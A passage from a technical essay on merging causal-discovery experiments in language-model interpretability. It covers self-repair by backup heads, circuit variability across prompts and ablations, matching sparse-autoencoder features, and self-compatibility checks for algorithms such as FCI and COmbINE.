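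The rule allows an intervention to remove an edge that appears in the intact data, but not to add one. It closely resembles the rule that Rantanen and colleagues use to connect experiments, which says that independences persist under further interventions. A researcher could check the first rule without a SAT solver by listing every edge that appears only after an ablation.

If such an edge persists however much data the researcher collects, the conflict is at the population level, and one of COmbINE's assumptions must be false. Only the last step of the proof uses faithfulness, to infer a dependence in the intact data from a path in the graph. If the experiments are otherwise sound, faithfulness must have failed in the intact network.

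### A toy network with a perfect backup

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares backup heads to a puzzle that philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers.

A small network can do the same. Let S be a signal that is never negative. The primary part P copies it, and the backup Q supplies whatever is missing:

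P = S

Q = max(0, S − P)

output = P + Q.

| S | Q, intact | Output, intact | Q, with P set to 0 | Output, with P set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose two teams each record S, P and Q. The first leaves the network intact and finds that Q is always zero, so Q looks unconnected to S. The second ablates P and finds that Q rises and falls with S. By the rule, the first team should have found an edge between S and Q as well. No graph can fit both findings, and more data will not help, because Q will be zero in every intact run.

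Skipping tests on variables that never vary, as with the target of a zero ablation, does not always avoid this. Suppose that P is a noisy copy of S, P = S + e, where the noise e is independent of S. In the intact network, Q is now max(0, −e), which varies but is still independent of S, because the direct influence of S on Q and its influence through P cancel exactly.

FCI then makes a second mistake. P influences Q, as a randomised patch to P would show, but FCI concludes that P is a collider and so cannot influence Q. It does so because it finds that S and P are dependent, that P and Q are dependent, and that S and Q are independent without conditioning on P. The intact data can't reveal the mistake, since a network in which P really was a collider would produce the same independences.

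In this kind of false absence, S and Q are independent even though both vary and we condition on nothing. The earlier false absences arise when some variables determine others, because conditioning on a variable then removes variation that the test needs.

Exact cancellation also hides effects when one part merely counteracts another. Mueller retells an example in which a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, which saves the hiker's life. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so boulders and survival are independent unless someone prevents the hiker from ducking. Similarly, if a later part of a network exactly cancelled P's effect on the output, neither intact runs nor patches to P would show any effect. An edge between P and the output would appear only when a researcher ablated the cancelling part.

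#### How close real networks come

Real self-repair is rarely exact. Suppose P carries 90% of the signal, so that

P = 0.9S + e

Q = S − P + u.

Let S have variance 1, and let the independent noise terms e and u each have variance 0.5. The correlation between S and Q is then about 0.1 in the intact network and 0.8 with P ablated. At COmbINE's default threshold, about 620 inputs are enough to detect the weaker correlation 80% of the time. The conflict is then only a sampling conflict, which a researcher can easily resolve by running more inputs.

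But if researchers ignore correlations below 0.1, the intact data will show no edge between S and Q at any sample size, while the ablated data will show a strong one. A cutoff can thus turn incomplete compensation into a lasting conflict. Such conflicts seem more likely in practice than those caused by exact cancellation.

### Which finding the ranking drops

In the toy network, COmbINE would usually make the right choice, accepting the edge between S and Q and dropping its absence. S and Q are so strongly linked in the ablated data that the p-value will be tiny, and edges can score far higher than absences. With the noisy copy, COmbINE also drops the false claim that P is a collider, because that claim depends on S and Q having no edge. If the second team patched P at random instead of zeroing it, the merged graph would contain all three true links: S–P, S–Q and P → Q.

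COmbINE could still drop a true edge if the ablation experiment is small. With the settings from the earlier examples, an edge with a p-value of 0.01 scores only about 4, while an absence with a p-value of 0.9 scores 14, so COmbINE would drop the edge. More ablation runs would correct this.

More runs do not help when the ablation itself is faulty. Feature F can look like a cause of the output score L only because editing it also changes an unrecorded feature whose direction overlaps with F's. If the two features are independent in normal runs, the pattern is the same as in the toy network, with no edge in the intact data and a clear edge after an intervention. COmbINE will again keep the edge, even though F does not cause L.

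The p-values do not indicate which assumption failed, so with large samples COmbINE will favor the intervention result either way. That choice is correct if faithfulness failed in the intact network and wrong if the intervention was not local.

A harder case arises when the ablation pushes a later head outside its normal range and the head starts responding to S. Like the backup Q, this head is inactive in normal runs and active after the ablation. An arrow from S to the head is correct if arrows mean that S would affect the head under some setting of the other variables, but if the graph should describe what the network does on ordinary text, both this arrow and the one from S to Q are misleading. Researchers cannot settle this from the data, so they have to decide in advance which graph they want.

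### Remedies

#### Weaker assumptions about independence

Zhalama and colleagues point out that assuming faithfulness where it fails can make findings contradict each other even if every test is correct. Their weaker assumption, adjacency-faithfulness, does not help with the toy network, because a direct influence cancels an indirect one. Their even weaker assumption about triangles (three variables that are all directly linked) fails too, because it would require S and Q to be dependent whenever we do not condition on P.

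Giving dependences infinite weight works here. The solver must fit the dependence between S and Q in the ablated data, so it drops the finding that they are independent in the intact data. Zhalama and colleagues show that for a single data set without hidden common causes, this weighting is another weakening of faithfulness, under which some graph always fits. But the weighting would also make the false edge from F to L impossible to remove, so it is safer for randomised patches to whole heads than for edits to single features.

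#### Ignoring absences in intact data

A more selective approach is to trust dependences in intact data but treat absences of dependence there as uninformative. This removes the conflict between S and Q, but it can also discard a lot of useful information. In the earlier example with X, Y, Z and W, the inferred edge between Y and Z depends on the absence of an edge between X and W in intact data. If we ignored that absence, the merged graph would have no solid edges.

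A compromise is to conclude that a link is absent only if no effect appears under randomised patches to other recorded variables. In the toy network, patching P would be enough to expose the link between S and Q. Researchers would not need a separate experiment for every combination of patches. If each experiment patches every variable with a probability of one half, using a separate source for each, the chance that P is patched and Q is left free is one in four. At least one of 20 experiments would then have this combination more than 99% of the time. If three main heads together hide a backup, all three have to be patched while the backup is left free, and it would take about 70 experiments to reach a 99% chance of that.

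This proposal is untested, and patching half of the recorded variables could push the network well outside its normal range. Patching fewer variables at a time would be less disruptive but would need more experiments.

#### Joint ablations

CoAx could reduce the number of combinations to try. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it needs 283 ablated runs per prompt, which is manageable even on an ordinary computer. Researchers could then record the highest-ranked heads alongside the main ones and patch both groups together. But they have to know the main heads already, and the control with the wrong heads shows that the ranking can fail badly otherwise.

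Joint ablations can help determine which conflicting finding to drop, but they do not remove the conflict by themselves. If the intact data still show no edge between S and Q, adding another experiment that shows one leaves the contradiction in place. But if ablating Q matters only when P is missing, as in the toy network, the edge is more likely to reflect a real backup than a side effect of editing P.

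#### Graphs for a stated context

Researchers could also learn separate graphs for the network with P intact and the network with P ablated, merging only experiments that share the same condition. In the toy network, Q would be unconnected in the first graph and linked to S in the second. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation of a self-repairing model should describe how responsibility shifts when part of a circuit fails.

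The number of conditions grows quickly. Three main heads that can each be intact or ablated give eight conditions, so each graph would draw on only a fraction of the experiments. "Ablated" is also too vague. Ahmad and colleagues show that zero and mean ablation remove different amounts of the signal on different prompts, so two teams that both ablate P could see different amounts of compensation. The context should therefore state the value they imposed.

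Pooling the data with a context variable, as Mooij and colleagues do, is a compromise. The algorithm keeps the edge between S and Q because they are dependent in the ablated half of the data, regardless of whether they are dependent in the intact half. The pooled graph does not show that the link is undetectable in normal runs, but researchers could add this by marking each edge with the conditions in which they detected it.

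Such marks would make the graph more useful for prediction. Even the correct graph of the toy network shows only that S influences P and Q, that P influences Q, and that P and Q affect the output. It does not show that ablating P alone leaves the output unchanged, or that ablating P and Q together reduces it to zero. To predict either result, a researcher also needs to know how strongly Q responds to S with and without P.

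## Whether separate experiments describe the same graph

Experiments on the same trained network may not describe the same graph if researchers choose different prompts, ablations or variables, even though the network's weights stay the same.

### Circuits that change from run to run

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a circuit depends on the words in the prompts. Each prompt listed five words, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words, and then repeated the first five. The model had to continue with the target word. The researchers grouped words into four bands by how common they were in the training data. In four conditions they drew the words from a single band, a different one each time, and in a fifth they mixed the bands.

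One study ran the pruning method ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, sampling new prompts for each run, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits, calculated as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Same band, new prompts | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
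| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Changing the band reduced the overlap slightly but reliably. Sampling new prompts of the same kind reduced it much more. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the connections found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. If we read each circuit as a causal graph in which a missing connection means no influence, the graphs would contradict each other about most of their edges.

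### Different circuits for one mechanism

Yet the circuits functioned similarly. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample from the same band, its accuracy was 99–102% of its accuracy on the sample used to find it. They also added the connections that ACDC had selected for only one band to those it had selected in every condition. This raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on the band the added connections were selected for. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the figure was 94–99%.

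Such a test is informative only if it can detect different mechanisms where they exist. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to recall a memorised answer. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on neuron blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by only 0.21. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

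The evidence for a single copying mechanism is good but incomplete. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In another test, they replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the new activations at least 94% of the time. However, in three of the five models this worked best at the last layer, where swapping activations is almost the same as swapping outputs. The test shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but provides little evidence about how the model finds it.

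The circuits can differ without contradicting each other because ACDC looks for a small set of connections that is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas a causal graph includes all the causes. In the earlier example, where either A or B can produce the output, one team's run may keep only A and another's only B. Each circuit is enough to produce the output, and both are part of the same causal graph, which has arrows from A and B to the output.

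A published circuit often lacks a connection only because the search found a circuit that works without it. COmbINE would treat the missing connection as evidence that there is no edge. A researcher should therefore merge the recordings used to find the circuits rather than the circuits.

### How the ablation and the scoring change the result

The choice of ablation can change which connections seem to matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with resample ablation, then remeasured them with zero and mean ablation. The table shows how much accuracy, as a fraction of all prompts, rose when they added a band's own connections to those shared by all conditions.

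| Model | Resample ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.127 | 0.401 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.001 | 0.361 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.001 | 0.427 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.004 | 0.141 |

A team that used zero ablation on Pythia-1.4B would conclude that these connections do almost nothing, but with resample ablation the same connections supply most of the circuit's accuracy. The results probably differ because zeroing everything outside the circuit damages the three largest models so badly that no small addition to the circuit can help.

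This also weakens one of the paper's arguments. With resample ablation, a band's own connections helped that band slightly more than the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this advantage an artefact because it disappeared with zero ablation, but zero ablation left the larger models with so little accuracy that a difference could hardly have appeared. With mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was two to four times as large as with resample ablation, although it was not statistically significant.

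Both results in the table can be true of one causal graph, since a connection may matter only while other parts of the network work normally. But if two teams draw arrows only for influences above the same cutoff and use different ablations, they will draw different graphs. They should either agree on an ablation or give COmbINE the recorded and imposed values from each run, so that it can test for dependence directly.

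Whether a study tests components or individual connections also matters. Many studies report a circuit as a list of components and test it by keeping every connection that leaves them. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with a stricter test that keeps only the connections ACDC had selected. For the connections shared by all conditions, accuracy was higher on the looser test by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B. A high score on the looser test is therefore weak evidence about the individual connections that make up a merged graph.

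### Rewordings, templates and models

To study differences in wording, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Patching*) took 12 tasks with 100 examples each, reworded every example five times, and computed the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights. This gradient shows which weights the model's answer is sensitive to. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the gradients for two rewordings of one example were on average 57% as far apart as those for two different examples. Across tasks, the figure ranged from 13% for a simple agreement task to 81% for questions about coloured objects.

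These percentages somewhat overstate the effect of wording. The distance between examples uses gradients averaged over five rewordings, which removes some noise, while the distance between rewordings uses single gradients. Even so, a circuit based on one wording could partly reflect that wording.

Zhang and colleagues address this by averaging the gradients over rewordings and looking for directions that many examples share. On the Mary-and-John task, the ten heads their method ranked highest were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The ranking depended little on the number of rewordings. With anywhere from 2 to 15, average precision, which measures how near the top the known heads rank, stayed between 0.65 and 0.68, compared with about 0.18 for random guessing. The study did not compare circuits found from separate sets of rewordings, so it does not show whether two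 teams with different wordings would find the same circuit.

Some evidence suggests that separate experiments may not describe the same graph. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues found that different templates for the Mary-and-John task lead to systematically different circuits in three models. The same name mover head can carry different internal signals depending on the template. In that case, N would not be the same variable in any useful sense across two experiments, even though it is the same head.

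The choice of prompts can also change the graph, even when the network's computation is the same, because prompts can create hidden common causes. Suppose one team chooses the names and drinks in its prompts independently, while another always pairs "Mary" with "tea". A feature for the name and a feature for the drink will be independent in the first team's data and dependent in the second's, so only the second team's graph should have a two-headed arrow between them. Neither team has made a mistake, and collecting more data will not resolve the conflict. The simplest solution is to run every experiment on the same mixture of prompts. If that is impossible, researchers could pool the data and record the prompt set as a context variable.

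Merging experiments on different models is riskier still. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues found nine heads that supported all 12 tasks, and all nine were in the first three layers. When they applied the same procedure to Pythia-160M, eight of the nine heads it selected were in layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, and the set had little clear effect on most tasks. The biologists in the protein study had to assume that healthy donors share a signalling pathway, but having the same layout is not enough to justify assuming that two language models share a causal graph.

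### When several explanations fit one network

Even with the same prompts and the same ablation, the evidence may support more than one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions, such as AND and OR, and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. A circuit could have several interpretations, and a network could match several algorithms under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

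Many circuits can each be sufficient for the same behavior, which is harmless if one merges the experiments' recordings. A separate problem is that many graphs can fit the same recordings. COmbINE uses dashed lines for edges that appear in only some of these graphs. But it takes the variables as given, so it cannot help when the disagreement is about which variables to use.

A small example shows why experiments may not settle that disagreement. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let

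L = x₁ + x₂ + noise.

One team records x₁ and x₂ and finds that both influence L. Another team describes the same activations with s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, which are also independent of each other, and finds that only s influences L. If each team patches its own variables one at a time, every result will fit its graph. Both graphs correctly describe the same mechanism, though the first has two arrows and the second has one.

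Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state which explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence, a set they call an equivalence class. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method may recover a variable that mixes the two. They also point out that a sparse autoencoder provides one set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but other sets may do so too. Likewise, an ablation that changes the output shows the effect of that ablation, but does not establish that the behaviour resides only in the ablated part.

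### Features that share a label but not a variable

An attention head has a fixed location in the network, but a feature is defined only relative to a particular autoencoder. Two autoencoders trained with different settings can divide the same activations into different features, and people may still give those features the same name.

Treating two different features as one variable can create a false route in the merged graph. Suppose two teams each have a feature labelled "repeated name". The first team patches D, the duplicate-token head, and finds that its feature responds. The second team patches its own feature and finds that L, the score difference, responds. If we treat the two features as a single variable F, the merged graph contains D → F → L and predicts that patching D will change L. But if D affects only the first team's feature, and only the second team's feature affects L,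 this route doesn't exist. COmbINE would not detect the error, because the two findings are consistent.

Labels are a poor guide to whether two features match. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active on just one word and its variants, which should be the easiest case. In GPT-2 small, only 64% of these features had an automatically generated description that contained the word. When they compared GPT-2 small with a Gemma model, 24% of the single-word features had a counterpart with a similar description. This figure compares descriptions across two different models, so it does not show how many features two autoencoders for the same model would share.

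Cho and colleagues also compared three families of autoencoders and found that features for the same word, in the same base model, could have different causal roles. Ablating single-word features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and autoencoder. The damage lasted in two of the families, but in the third, LlamaScope, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. Changing only the autoencoder's activation function reversed the direction of this difference, so Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training recipe explain the difference between families.

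If the graph left out effects below a cutoff, one of these features would have an arrow to the output and the other would not, even though both are active on the same word. A "Turkish" feature from one study can therefore be a bad substitute for a "Turkish" feature from another.

Differences in dictionary size add to the problem. Cho and colleagues found that wider dictionaries use more of their capacity for specific features, so a broad feature in a small dictionary might correspond to several narrow ones in a large dictionary, with no one-to-one match.

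Fortunately, a network researcher can check a proposed match directly, by running both autoencoders on the same activations and recording both features on every prompt. To count as one variable, the features should

- have nearly the same strength on the same tokens,
- have nearly the same direction in the activations,
- have nearly the same effect on later layers when patched.

If two features fail any of these tests, they should enter the graph as separate variables. Since the tests already require joint recordings, a researcher may as well use those recordings in the merge. But if the features are close but not identical, conditioning on one will remove most of the variation in the other, so it is safer to leave one out.

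### Self-compatibility

All these problems can produce graphs that are incompatible with each other. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) uses such incompatibilities to test causal discovery algorithms. The test runs an algorithm on all the recorded variables and on various subsets of them, then checks whether a single causal model could account for all the resulting graphs. If the algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset, the graphs will be compatible once there is enough data, so any incompatibility must come from a false assumption or from chance error.

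They illustrate this with the PC algorithm, which assumes no hidden common causes. Suppose the true graph is

A → X → Y ← B,

but A and Y happen to be independent, which violates faithfulness. This could happen if A determines only whether X is positive or negative, and Y depends only on the size of X.

Given X, Y and B, the PC algorithm finds that X and B are independent and correctly infers X → Y ← B. Given A, X and Y, it finds that A and Y are independent and infers A → X ← Y. The edge between X and Y points in opposite directions in the two graphs, so the second graph is wrong. More samples would not correct the error, and splitting the sample in two would not reveal it, because both halves would give the same wrong answer.

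#### What the experiments found

Faller and colleagues propose two incompatibility scores, both of which are zero when the graphs are compatible. The interventional score considers the variable pairs for which at least one graph implies a definite causal effect, and is the share of those pairs for which the graphs imply conflicting effects. The graphical score is the average number of differences between the graph learned from a subset of the variables and the part of the full graph, learned from all the variables, that is restricted to that subset.

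The main experiment used 100 simulated data sets with 10 recorded variables and some hidden ones. It used RCD, an algorithm for linear relations that allows hidden common causes, and 40 random subsets of five variables. Many of the graphs were incompatible, although the data met RCD's assumptions. Data sets with a worse interventional score tended to have more errors in the full graph, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the density of the true graph.

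They then used the scores to choose between two thresholds for the independence tests:

| Algorithm and score | Chose the better threshold | Chose the worse threshold |
|---|---|---|
| RCD, interventional | 68% | 28% |
| RCD, graphical | 69% | 27% |
| FCI, interventional | 62% | 24% |
| FCI, graphical | 68% | 18% |

In the remaining cases, the two thresholds gave equally accurate graphs. The FCI results matter most here, because COmbINE runs FCI on each data set. Self-compatibility would at least give researchers a reason to choose one threshold over another. That choice may have affected the main result of the protein study.

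The scores worked less well for choosing between algorithms. When Faller and colleagues compared PC with another algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes, the graphical score picked the more accurate one in 43% of cases and the less accurate one in 25%. The interventional score did worse than chance, picking the more accurate one in 28% of cases and the less accurate one in 40%. Leaving out variables can create hidden common causes, so these algorithms can give incompatible results on subsets even if their assumptions hold for the full set.

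#### Why a perfect score is not proof

An algorithm can produce graphs that don't contradict each other because they contain very little information. Faller and colleagues describe one that orders the variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It then draws an arrow from each variable to every later one and a two-headed arrow between every pair. The resulting graphs are always compatible, even though the order has nothing to do with causation.

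Results were similar on real protein measurements for which a reference graph exists. RCD had the most errors but a perfect interventional score, probably because its full graph did not imply any definite causal effects. FCI, when combined with a test for nonlinear dependence, had a perfect graphical score, but its graph differed from the reference by 24 edits. PC's score was slightly worse, at 0.68, and its graph differed by 20 edits, although distances for different types of graph are not strictly comparable.

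FCI can also make errors that are consistent across every subset. In the earlier example, A → X → Y ← B with A and Y independent, FCI's rules lead it to find colliders at both X and Y, given perfect tests. It therefore infers a hidden common cause, X ↔ Y, instead of the true arrow X → Y. This wrong graph fits the results for every subset of the variables, so the self-compatibility test passes. This case is more worrying for COmbINE than the PC example is.

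A randomised patch to X would reveal the mistake, because Y would change. Self-compatibility works best as a quick first check, followed by interventions to find the errors it misses.

### Checking experiments before merging them

The following procedure adapts the idea to COmbINE, and nobody appears to have tested it. It checks each experiment separately before comparing experiments, so that a failure can be traced to a likely cause.

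1. Split each data set into random, overlapping subsets of its variables. With 16 variables, 40 subsets of eight would include each pair about nine times.
2. Run FCI on the full set and on every subset, and give all the findings to COmbINE's solver as if they came from separate experiments with the same intervention. Record the share of findings that COmbINE has to drop.
3. Repeat this with more prompts and a stricter threshold. If the share does not fall towards zero, an assumption probably fails within that experiment.
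4. Compare the experiments that pass. Take the unpatched runs from each and keep only the variables they share. If the graphs for these variables conflict, the experiments differ in their prompts or in what their variables mean.
5. To find out which, run one team's prompts through the other team's measurements. If the conflict disappears, the prompts were responsible.

Step 2 needs a baseline, because some conflicts will arise by chance and Faller and colleagues do not specify how much incompatibility is too much. A researcher could simulate data of the same size from the merged graph, where the assumptions hold by design, and count how many findings COmbINE drops from the simulated data.

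Compatibility can also lead to predictions about variables that nobody recorded together. Faller and colleagues prove one such result for an idealised version of RCD. Suppose this version finds D → I in one data set and I → N in another, with no hidden common cause in either. The only joint result compatible with both is that D and N are independent given I. If such predictions often fail for pairs that are easy to record together, there is little reason to trust the merged graph for the other pairs.
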